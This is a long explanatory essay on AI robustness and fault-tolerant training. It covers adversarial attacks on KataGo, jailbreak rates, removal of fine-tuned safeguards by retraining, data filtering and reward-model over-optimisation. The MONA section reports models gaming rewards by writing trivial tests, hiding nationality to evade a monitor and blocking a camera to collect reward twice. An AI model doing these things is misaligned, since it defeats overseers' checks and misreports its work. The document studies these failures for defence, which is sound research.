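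The same essay gives figures for the gap in image recognition. DensePure, one of the best certified methods of 2022, had a certified accuracy of 77.8% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. At three times the radius, its certified accuracy fell to 54.6%. The best ordinary classifier labelled 91.0% of unaltered pictures correctly, and AlexNet had reached 62% in 2012.

Defences without a proof have made more progress. The essay reports that DiffPure, a leading method of its day, was 43% accurate under attack and 74% accurate on clean pictures. Zaremba and colleagues cite a later classifier that reached 71% under attack and 83.9% on clean pictures after adversarial training on about five billion examples. But the 71% figure covers only the attacks the testers tried, and a better attack could lower it.

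### The superhuman Go program that lost to a weak player

These weaknesses can persist even in a system that is very good at its task. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, was a good test because it plays far better than any human and Go is adversarial by nature. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's weights. It was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

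Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It wins against KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to defend from capture. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, the adversary won 72% of games. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each of the three programs.

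| Defence | New adversary's method | Positions searched per move by the defender | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the attack | A new trick, unrelated to rings | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on positions from the attack (later version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A ring of a different shape | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
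| Different network design | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks they were built to stop. KataGo's practice stopped the original adversary from winning at all, and the nine rounds meant that new attacks took more computing power. The adversary that won 81% of games at the lower search setting won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But that adversary had needed less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender. The trained networks seem to have learned particular shapes of ring, whereas a beginner who has seen one ring captured can recognise the next, whatever its shape. Since changing the network design did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and so may never meet a strategy it would not choose.

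They still think full robustness may be possible in Go. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and in the nine-round loop, finding the attacks took eighteen times as much as learning to resist them. If researchers could find varied attacks with less computing power, they might eventually train the system to resist all possible attacks. This is more promising for Go, which has few legal moves and a clear winner, than for a chatbot that has to answer any question.

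### Safety fine-tuning

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a vast collection and picks up harmful knowledge along with the rest. Developers then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. Some of these pair a harmful request with a refusal. Next, people or other models usually compare alternative answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model towards answers with high predicted scores. (The main model can also learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which is the subject of the next section.)

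Fine-tuning of this kind changes how the model uses its knowledge more than it changes the knowledge itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain. Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the wrapper by training the model further. According to the paper, a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards, and even training on harmless text can undo them by accident.

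Developers who keep their weights secret avoid that problem, but outsiders can still try different prompts. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an account of the International AI Safety Report in the trade outlet Help Net Security, puts the success rate at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance.

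The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that current techniques for managing risk are improving but insufficient. It also finds it unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If fine-tuning only hides knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes curating training data as a key measure for models whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models or rely on the monitors and filters that a company places around a model on its own servers.

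O'Brien and colleagues provide the most detailed public test. They wanted to train models that lacked what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 papers on such subjects. They then searched every training document for these terms, and more than 90% contained too few to need further checking. They used a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to filter the rest.

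The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the filtered subjects, and no better than chance on one type of test. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

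The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, for up to 10,000 steps. The models still lagged behind an unfiltered one. This was more than ten times as much retraining as the best fine-tuned safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly eroded those safeguards but made no difference to the filtered models.

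O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much this proves. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be the supply of good data, because anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run many thousands. The proxy data set and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to assemble. Their models were also small, had no training as chatbots and answered only short test questions.

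Even if nobody retrains it, a filtered model can still use harmful information it is given. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it and did well, so a model with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. The researchers therefore call for defence in depth. They added circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, while filtering held up far better against retraining, so the two measures complement each other, as detectors A and C did in the earlier example. But no combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied information. Stopping such an attack would require a different kind of layer, such as a limit on who can alter the model or on what it can look up.

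They give two reasons why reading from the prompt may matter less than it seems. A person who can find dangerous information for the model to read could read it without the model. And a company that controls access to its model could give trusted biologists a database of the missing knowledge while keeping it from everyone else. The first argument is weaker for a capable model, which may help a person understand and apply the information as well as find it.

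Filtering also suits some faults much better than others. Knowledge of a laboratory technique comes from a few specialised documents, so removing them leaves a gap in what the model knows, but a model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or willing to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on data without toxic text sometimes became easier to attack, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise what they should avoid. They offer this distinction between knowledge and behaviour as a hypothesis, and it fits the results so far.

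In image generation, where harmful content is common, filtering has had a more modest effect. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that filtering cut unsafe pictures from 28.2% to 18.3% of outputs under adversarial prompts, with no measurable loss of quality. Adding a safer text encoder, the component that turns the user's words into a form the image model can use, reduced this to 9.6%. Later training undid part of the benefit of filtering.

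### The safety tax

Every preventive measure reduces performance or takes extra money or time. This matters for safety because developers are less likely to use a measure that puts them far behind their competitors.

Making a system robust to worst-case inputs can directly reduce its accuracy. Suppose a classifier can use either one sturdy feature of a picture, which is right 95% of the time, or hundreds of faint patterns. Together the patterns are almost always right, but an attacker can reverse them with invisible changes. A classifier that uses the patterns does nearly perfectly on ordinary pictures but fails under attack, while one that uses only the sturdy feature is right 95% of the time in both cases. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that such a trade-off exists in a simplified setting. In practice, according to the FAR.AI essay, DensePure's accuracy on clean pictures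 was 84%, a level that ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. Protection against one type of attack can also weaken protection against another.

Prevention does not always have such large drawbacks. Howe and colleagues found that accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. In Go, no trade-off is necessary, because the best possible player would also be impossible to exploit. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training, though they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The model would also be less useful to a biologist with a legitimate question about the missing subjects.

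The main drawbacks of data filtering are delay and uncertainty. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experiments with pretraining data can be expensive and error-prone, and they produce results slowly. A developer who finds a bad filter only after training may have to choose between retraining the model and releasing it with the fault.

### Will more capable models become robust anyway?

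Optimists argue that much of this effort will be unnecessary. They think present systems are easy to fool because they understand so little, and that a system that understood pictures or requests as well as a person would be about as hard to fool. The FAR.AI essay is sceptical but acknowledges some evidence for this argument. Pretraining on more data makes image classifiers more robust, and even KataGo struggles with positions that need careful counting.

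If "more capable" just means bigger, the evidence suggests that more capable models are not consistently harder to attack. Howe and colleagues compared models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters that had received no safety training. On film reviews, an attack that succeeded almost every time against the smallest model succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model more than fifty times the size of another was easier to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computing power an attacker needs, also reports results consistent with size alone not being a reliable defence. Using more computing power for an attack does predictably help the attacker.

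Size looks more useful when combined with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, although each example took more compute. Howe and colleagues found that the attacker had the advantage at any fixed model size. If the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the compute. But this advantage shrank as models grew, and if the trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. This is the best quantitative support the optimists have, though it extrapolates from text classifiers much smaller than today's leading models.

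Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more thinking time protects reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, against attacks. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, with no adversarial training for the tasks. On tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as solving a sum while ignoring text in a marked section, the success rate of attacks often fell as thinking time grew, in many cases to near zero. Extra thinking helped much less with requests for harmful information, because attackers could find wordings that the policy did not clearly allow or forbid. Unlike most defences, extra thinking also improves ordinary performance, but it adds to the developer's costs for every answer.

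Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in twelve open models. As the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model went from ignoring about 35% of the instructions planted in its input to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

They also found that longer reasoning is riskier when attackers can see it. If each token has a probability of at least q of revealing something harmful or secret, a chain of L tokens does so with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − q)^L. With q at 1 in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In their tests, the share of cases in which one model's reasoning revealed nothing harmful or secret fell from about 90% to below 20% over that range. Hiding the reasoning removes much of the danger, but a model that uses tools while reasoning can still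 do harm before it reaches an answer.

Extra reasoning does not make up for a lack of robustness either, and it seems to work best when combined with adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and that model size does not explain the difference. Its explanation is that reasoning helps more when an attacked input resembles something in the training data, so even light training on attacked examples should make later reasoning more effective.

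KataGo remains the hardest case for optimists to explain, because it was far above human level, searched millions of positions ahead and still lost. They can reply that KataGo learned only from playing itself, while a language model learns from human writing and can follow a rule that someone explains to it. The results on thinking time somewhat support that reply. In 2023 the FAR.AI essay gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would be. These were subjective guesses made before reasoning models appeared, and a figure higher than 20% would be defensible now. But making attacks harder is enough only if the resources they require grow faster than the resources attackers are willing to commit, and Howe and colleagues point out that more capable models are also more attractive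 targets.

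## Can a training method tolerate a faulty reward model or overseer?

Some training methods can tolerate particular faults in the reward model or overseer that judges the main system, but none tested so far tolerates all of them. Developers can limit how hard training pushes the main system towards high scores, retrain the judge as its mistakes come to light, combine several judges, or stop rewarding plans that nobody can evaluate. Each measure depends on assumptions about the judge's errors, and some of these look doubtful for systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

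### Why the main system exploits its helpers

People cannot rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers use helper models, such as the reward model described in the last section, to train or check the main system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that most plans for making AI systems do what their developers intend depend on such helpers, and that the helpers will be exploitable.

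Like any other model, a helper misjudges some inputs. If training rewards the main system for high scores from the helper, it pushes the main system towards the inputs that the helper overrates. The main system then ends up with behaviour that scores well but that people would reject. This can happen even if the main system is neither clever nor deceitful, because the training algorithm alone can act as the adversary by increasing the score. In the Go experiments, an adversary that began by playing at random was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's own training time, or 6% once KataGo's developer had hardened it.

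How likely this is depends on the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. Ability depends on computing power and on information, since it is easier to fool a helper whose weights one can read than one whose existence one can only guess at. The incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the training signal. The essay gives these ratings, which its authors call subjective:

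| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. This makes people harder to fool, but the main system is still rewarded for fooling both them and their assistants. Imitation learning only rewards a model for matching human examples, which is safer but limits it to roughly human performance. Iterated distillation and amplification tries to get past that limit by having a model that imitates people consult copies of itself, training a new model to imitate the result,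 and repeating the cycle. The copies are in a good position to exploit one another, but they are not rewarded for doing so.

Auditing tools, which look for bad behaviour or inspect the model's internal workings, give no direct training signal, but their results can still influence training. A company that has spent heavily on a model will rarely discard it after one bad audit. It will probably adjust the training and try again, and if it does this often enough, it may end up with a model that has only learned to pass the audits.

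Robust helpers would remove the problem, but the essay's guesses, quoted in the last section, add up to an 80% chance that developers will have to train the first world-transforming systems with vulnerable helpers. Those guesses use a low bar for robustness, which counts as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if people could still cheat it in a trade.

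### Designing for helpers that fail

The FAR.AI essay therefore favours what it calls fault-tolerant alignment. It compares robustness to fixing the security holes in a program, and fault tolerance to limiting the program's privileges so that a hole does less damage. It suggests several ways to do this:

- **Isolate the helpers.** If a helper is not needed for training, the main system should have no way to query it, and developers should not train on its results.
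- **Use different kinds of helper.** A developer can then afford to have some of them fooled, as long as one still raises the alarm. Averaging similar models is not enough, because an input that fools one often fools the others.
- **Apply less pressure.** Training can start from a model that imitates people and add only as much optimisation as the helper can withstand.
- **Rewind.** After people have corrected the overseer, the developer returns the main system to an earlier saved version and trains it again. The overseer then only has to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly, and a difference between the two runs may reveal an exploit.

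The essay offered these as research directions. Researchers have since learned most about reducing the pressure and combining helpers.

### The KL penalty and best-of-n sampling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback already includes a limit on pressure. It looks for a model π that maximises

average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The first term pulls π towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The second penalises it for moving away from π₀, and measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

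KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over answers y that π gives

The divergence is zero if both models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gave. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The weight λ is the amount of reward that offsets one nat of divergence. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/λ). If one answer scores two points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 7 when λ is 1, and by about 55 when λ is 0.5.

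The penalty helps because a reward model learns from a limited range of answers, and its scores are more trustworthy close to that range. But the penalty does not correct any of the reward model's errors, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). It also holds back the model being trained when the reward model is right.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to apply a chosen amount of pressure. The model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing any weights. Suppose that an answer beats a fraction u of the model's other answers. If there are no ties, selection makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With n = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

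KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, so a selected answer is typically about six times as likely as under the base model. The formula is an upper bound, because a model may write the same answer twice. The distance grows slowly, to 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how much optimisation a reward model can withstand. To avoid paying people for a huge number of ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its scores "gold". This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies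 and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gold score well:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much optimisation improves true quality at first, and β how quickly exploitation reduces that gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that value of d, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

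Larger reward models trained on more data could withstand more optimisation pressure, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they learned almost nothing. Reassuringly, a main model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no faster than one with 1.2 billion, though Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. This result may depend on the training settings. Stopping early helps if the developer knows where the gold score peaks, but a real developer has no gold score and would have to find the peak using human judgments.

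The experiment probably understates the problem. People sometimes prefer answers that only look right, but the experiment omits these mistakes because it treats the gold model as correct by definition. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with the same variance, quality would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score.

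### The heavy-tail theorem

Even independent noise can ruin training if extreme errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), as it does for financial returns.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some model can reach any average reward, however high, while keeping its KL divergence from the base model as small as you like. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and not from true quality, such a model may be no better than the base model. The paper names this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

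A worked example shows why the penalty fails. Suppose the base model's answers have a reward above t with probability 1/t³, so a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. A new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average reward is about 15 points higher, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.15 nats. If it instead gave answers with rewards above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 answers, it would gain the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the rewards followed a bell curve of similar width, a 15-point gain would require a KL divergence of more than 100 nats.

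The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, and neither seems to have heavy tails. When they scored tens of thousands of texts, the distributions mostly looked like bell curves. They also searched for the text that one of the reward models would score highest. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would use up 13 nats, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They searched only a tiny part of the possible texts, so there could still be rarer and larger errors.

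A second, more encouraging theorem shows that loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, apparently with light-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues suspect that quality and error are not independent. For example, a reward model's errors might average zero at every level of quality but be large only for middling answers. Middling answers with large positive errors would then get the highest scores.

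So the theorem is not evidence that current training is about to fail catastrophically. It shows that a KL penalty guarantees nothing without some knowledge of the errors. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training from human feedback has worked so far. Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by putting an upper and lower limit on the reward. That suits a chatbot better than an agent that trades shares, which would then receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

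### Does retraining the reward model solve the problem?

Critics of the FAR.AI essay replied that ordinary training from human feedback is already fairly fault-tolerant, because developers keep updating the reward model. When the main system starts exploiting a mistake in the reward model, people rate some of the resulting answers, and their ratings correct the mistake as training continues. The reward model therefore only has to be right, on the whole, about the answers that the main system currently gives, rather than about every possible input. On this view, a lack of robustness only means that developers need more human ratings, and larger models seem to need fewer.

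Gao and colleagues' formula supports this, given some assumptions. If developers divide the training into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each, the final score is

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

For a fixed total distance, going from 1 round to 10 helps as much as going from 10 to 100. But if developers retrain whenever the main system has moved a fixed distance s, then k = d/s and the formula becomes d(α − β log s). If s is small enough, this rises steadily with d and never peaks, as the critics claim.

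The calculation assumes that distances add up from round to round and that α and β stay the same. The second assumption is the doubtful one, because it requires people to judge a heavily trained model's answers as reliably as they judged the first ones, and to supply enough new ratings each round. Gao and colleagues left both assumptions for others to test.

The number of ratings could be a serious obstacle. One of the essay's authors answered the critics that it might grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one. A newer result gives this some support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as

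√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further optimisation gains nothing without more data, and doubling log M means squaring M. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 100 million to improve the best achievable performance by about 40%. The formula fits the experiments very well, though here too a large reward model stood in for people. It measures distance from a single reference model, however. The critics had in mind a reward model that learns from the main system's latest answers, and the number of ratings may then grow much more slowly.

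Critics also pointed out that some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the main model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described it accurately. Correcting for answer length did not fix it and may have made it worse.

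The two sides also disagree about how much an exploit matters if people notice it later. One critic expected such failures to be harmless and to appear early, when companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix them. The essay raised the concern that rewarding bad behaviour in training may have a lasting effect on the model, and that later corrections might teach it to hide the behaviour better instead of removing it. Rewinding the main system to an earlier version is meant to avoid this risk, but it requires repeated training.

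The critics' argument is strong as long as people recognise bad answers. The critics accepted that condition, but people do not always meet it. The essay mentions a training process in which a system learned to look as if it was grasping an object, which satisfied the human judges.

### Several reward models

If one reward model makes mistakes, a developer can use several and trust an answer less when their scores differ. How much this helps depends on how different the models are. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the sample of training text. They made five reward models from each, again with different seeds, and repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks.

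The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. An ensemble can use this disagreement. Summaries selected by single reward models of the largest size beat those of the starting model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with ensembles of five that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with ensembles of five that were pretrained separately.

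Reinforcement learning applied more pressure and exposed the mistakes that all five reward models shared. When the main model was trained to be a helpful assistant, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors. All five reward models scored these changes as improvements.

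This is the problem of shared hard inputs that Littlewood and Miller described for software, except that training actively searches for those inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues think the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when inputs are far from their training data. A cautious rule for combining the scores, such as taking the lowest of five, does not help if all five are too high.

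Eisenstein and colleagues first judged the results of the experiment with a larger reward model trained on the same data as the others. They found more exploitation when they used a language model that had not been trained on those data. A developer who evaluates a system with a model closely related to the one used to train it will probably overestimate how well the training went.

Training five models from scratch is expensive, so later researchers have looked for cheaper designs. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share most of their network and differ only in their final layers, others that differ in small sets of added weights, and others that merge several models by averaging their parameters. These designs save money by sharing more between members, but they probably lose some protection, since separate pretraining gave the best protection in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

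### Rewarding only what the overseer understands

All the methods so far fail if neither the reward models nor the people behind them can recognise bad behaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that tolerates this in one important case, where the bad behaviour is a multi-step plan.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

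reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

An early action can therefore earn credit because it sets up a large reward later, even if nobody understands why it works. MONA maximises

reward now + overseer's approval now

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, and it must not depend on what actually happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and his co-authors at Google DeepMind prove that under this rule an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer to win approval for the present step.

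Three small experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The feedback on the tests covered their correctness but not their thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

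In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant favourably and an English one with doubt. The MONA model did about as well as the permitted information allowed, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

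The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box and stopped. The researchers also made the overseer's forecasts less accurate. With noisier forecasts, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons gave good results without cheating.

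The protection disappears if information about outcomes gets into the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from the rewritten application. The hidden signals came back because the copy responded to them, even though this change looks like a sensible way to improve the forecast. A developer who uses MONA therefore has to accept forecasts that are worse than they could be.

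The evidence is limited to toy problems. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act like a bad programmer so that training could improve it. A model trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer does not understand. A well-known example of such a strategy is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems and would improve monitoring first. They developed it for later systems whose plans people can no longer check.

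MONA does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that detects each test and prints the expected answer. The designer has to divide the work into steps that the overseer can judge accurately, and use another method to make those judgements reliable.

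## Why add a check that is simpler than the system it guards?

A simple check can protect a complex system because engineers can examine the check thoroughly enough to trust it. The check is also less likely to share the complex system's defects, and its own failures are easier to foresee. Engineers have used such checks successfully in aircraft and other machines whose safe states they can describe with equations. The argument applies only partly to language models, because nobody has a short definition of a safe answer.

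### What makes a simple check trustworthy

The reward models in the last section were themselves complex, and nobody could list the inputs they would score wrongly. By contrast, the output of a program that sorts a list of names is easy to check, even though the fastest sorting methods are intricate. One pass down the list shows whether every name is in order, and a little more work shows whether any are missing. A programmer can prove this check correct, and the proof still holds if someone replaces the sorting program.

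The check is also unlikely to fail on the same lists as the sorting program. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together partly because their programmers were all solving the same difficult problem, whereas checking that a list is in order is a different and much easier problem than sorting it. Because a simple device can fail in only a few ways, its designers have a good chance of planning for all of them.

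Leveson (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020) gives the example of nuclear bombs, whose designers relied on simple mechanical systems instead of software to prevent accidental detonation. They followed three principles. Isolation keeps stray energy away from the detonators. Incompatibility means only a signal unlike anything a fire or short circuit would produce can arm the bomb. Inoperability means that in an accident a vital part stops working before the isolation fails. No bomb has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, even in the aircraft crashes at Palomares and Thule, but there have been too few accidents to tell how much simplicity contributed. Leveson also singles out the Space Shuttle's on-board control software for its reliability, so complex systems can be dependable too.

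A check can only be as simple as its task allows. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum distinguish the complexity of a program from the complexity of the problem it solves. They define a problem's complexity as that of its simplest version that is still complete and accurate. Good programming can reduce the program's complexity but not the problem's.

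### Sha's calculation

The computer scientist Lui Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, asked whether diverse software is really more reliable when the resources for developing it are limited. He assumed that complexity breeds bugs, that the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and that every budget is finite. A simple formula that fits these assumptions is:

R = exp(−kCt/E)

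R is a program's reliability, the probability that it runs for a time t without failing. C is its logical complexity, roughly the number of cases someone would have to check to verify it. E is the effort put into developing it, and k is a constant. If k and t are 1, a program with a complexity of 1 that took 10 units of effort to develop has a reliability of exp(−0.1), or about 0.905.

Now suppose three teams share the 10 units and the system takes a majority vote of their versions. Each version gets a third of the effort, so its reliability r is exp(−0.3), or 0.741. The vote is right if at least two versions are right, which has probability 3r² − 2r³, or 0.833. The voting system is less reliable than the single program, even though the calculation assumes the versions fail independently.

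The alternative is to spend 9 units on the main program and 1 unit on a fallback that performs only the essential functions and has a complexity of 0.1. The main program's reliability falls slightly, to 0.895. The fallback has a reliability of 0.905, the same as the original program's, for a tenth of the effort. If a switch always hands over when the main program fails, the essential functions are lost only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.105 × 0.095, or about 0.01, so the system's reliability is 0.99.

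The same formula gives these results for a larger budget:

| Design | 10 units of effort | 100 units of effort |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| Three versions and a majority vote | 0.833 | 0.997 |
| Two full versions and a perfect switch | 0.967 | 0.9996 |
| Full version, simple fallback with a tenth of the effort, and a perfect switch | 0.990 | 0.9999 |

Voting among three versions does worse than a single version when effort is scarce, but better above about 22 units of effort. The simple fallback is best at both budgets, though part of the gain comes from the switch. With 10 units, adding a perfect switch and a second full version cuts the chance of failure from 9.5% to 3.3%. Making the second version simple cuts it further, to 1%.

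These figures depend on two assumptions. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides summarising Sha's paper, Foo notes that Sha assumed independent faults for voting and a perfect acceptance test for switching, and admitted that neither is easy to achieve. The 0.99 requires both. It would fall to 0.95 if half of the fallback's failures came when the main program had also failed, and to 0.94 if the failures were independent but the switch noticed only half of the main program's failures. Still, the switch would have to notice only about 11% of failures for the design to beat a single program, ignoring the effort of building the switch and any harm from switching needlessly.

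The advantage grows over long periods. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's own, uses the example of a component that runs for ten years on average before failing. Under the formula, one such component has a 22% chance of lasting fifteen years. A system of three with a majority vote has only a 13% chance, because most of the components have probably failed by then. A system of one component and a backup a tenth as complex has an 89% chance.

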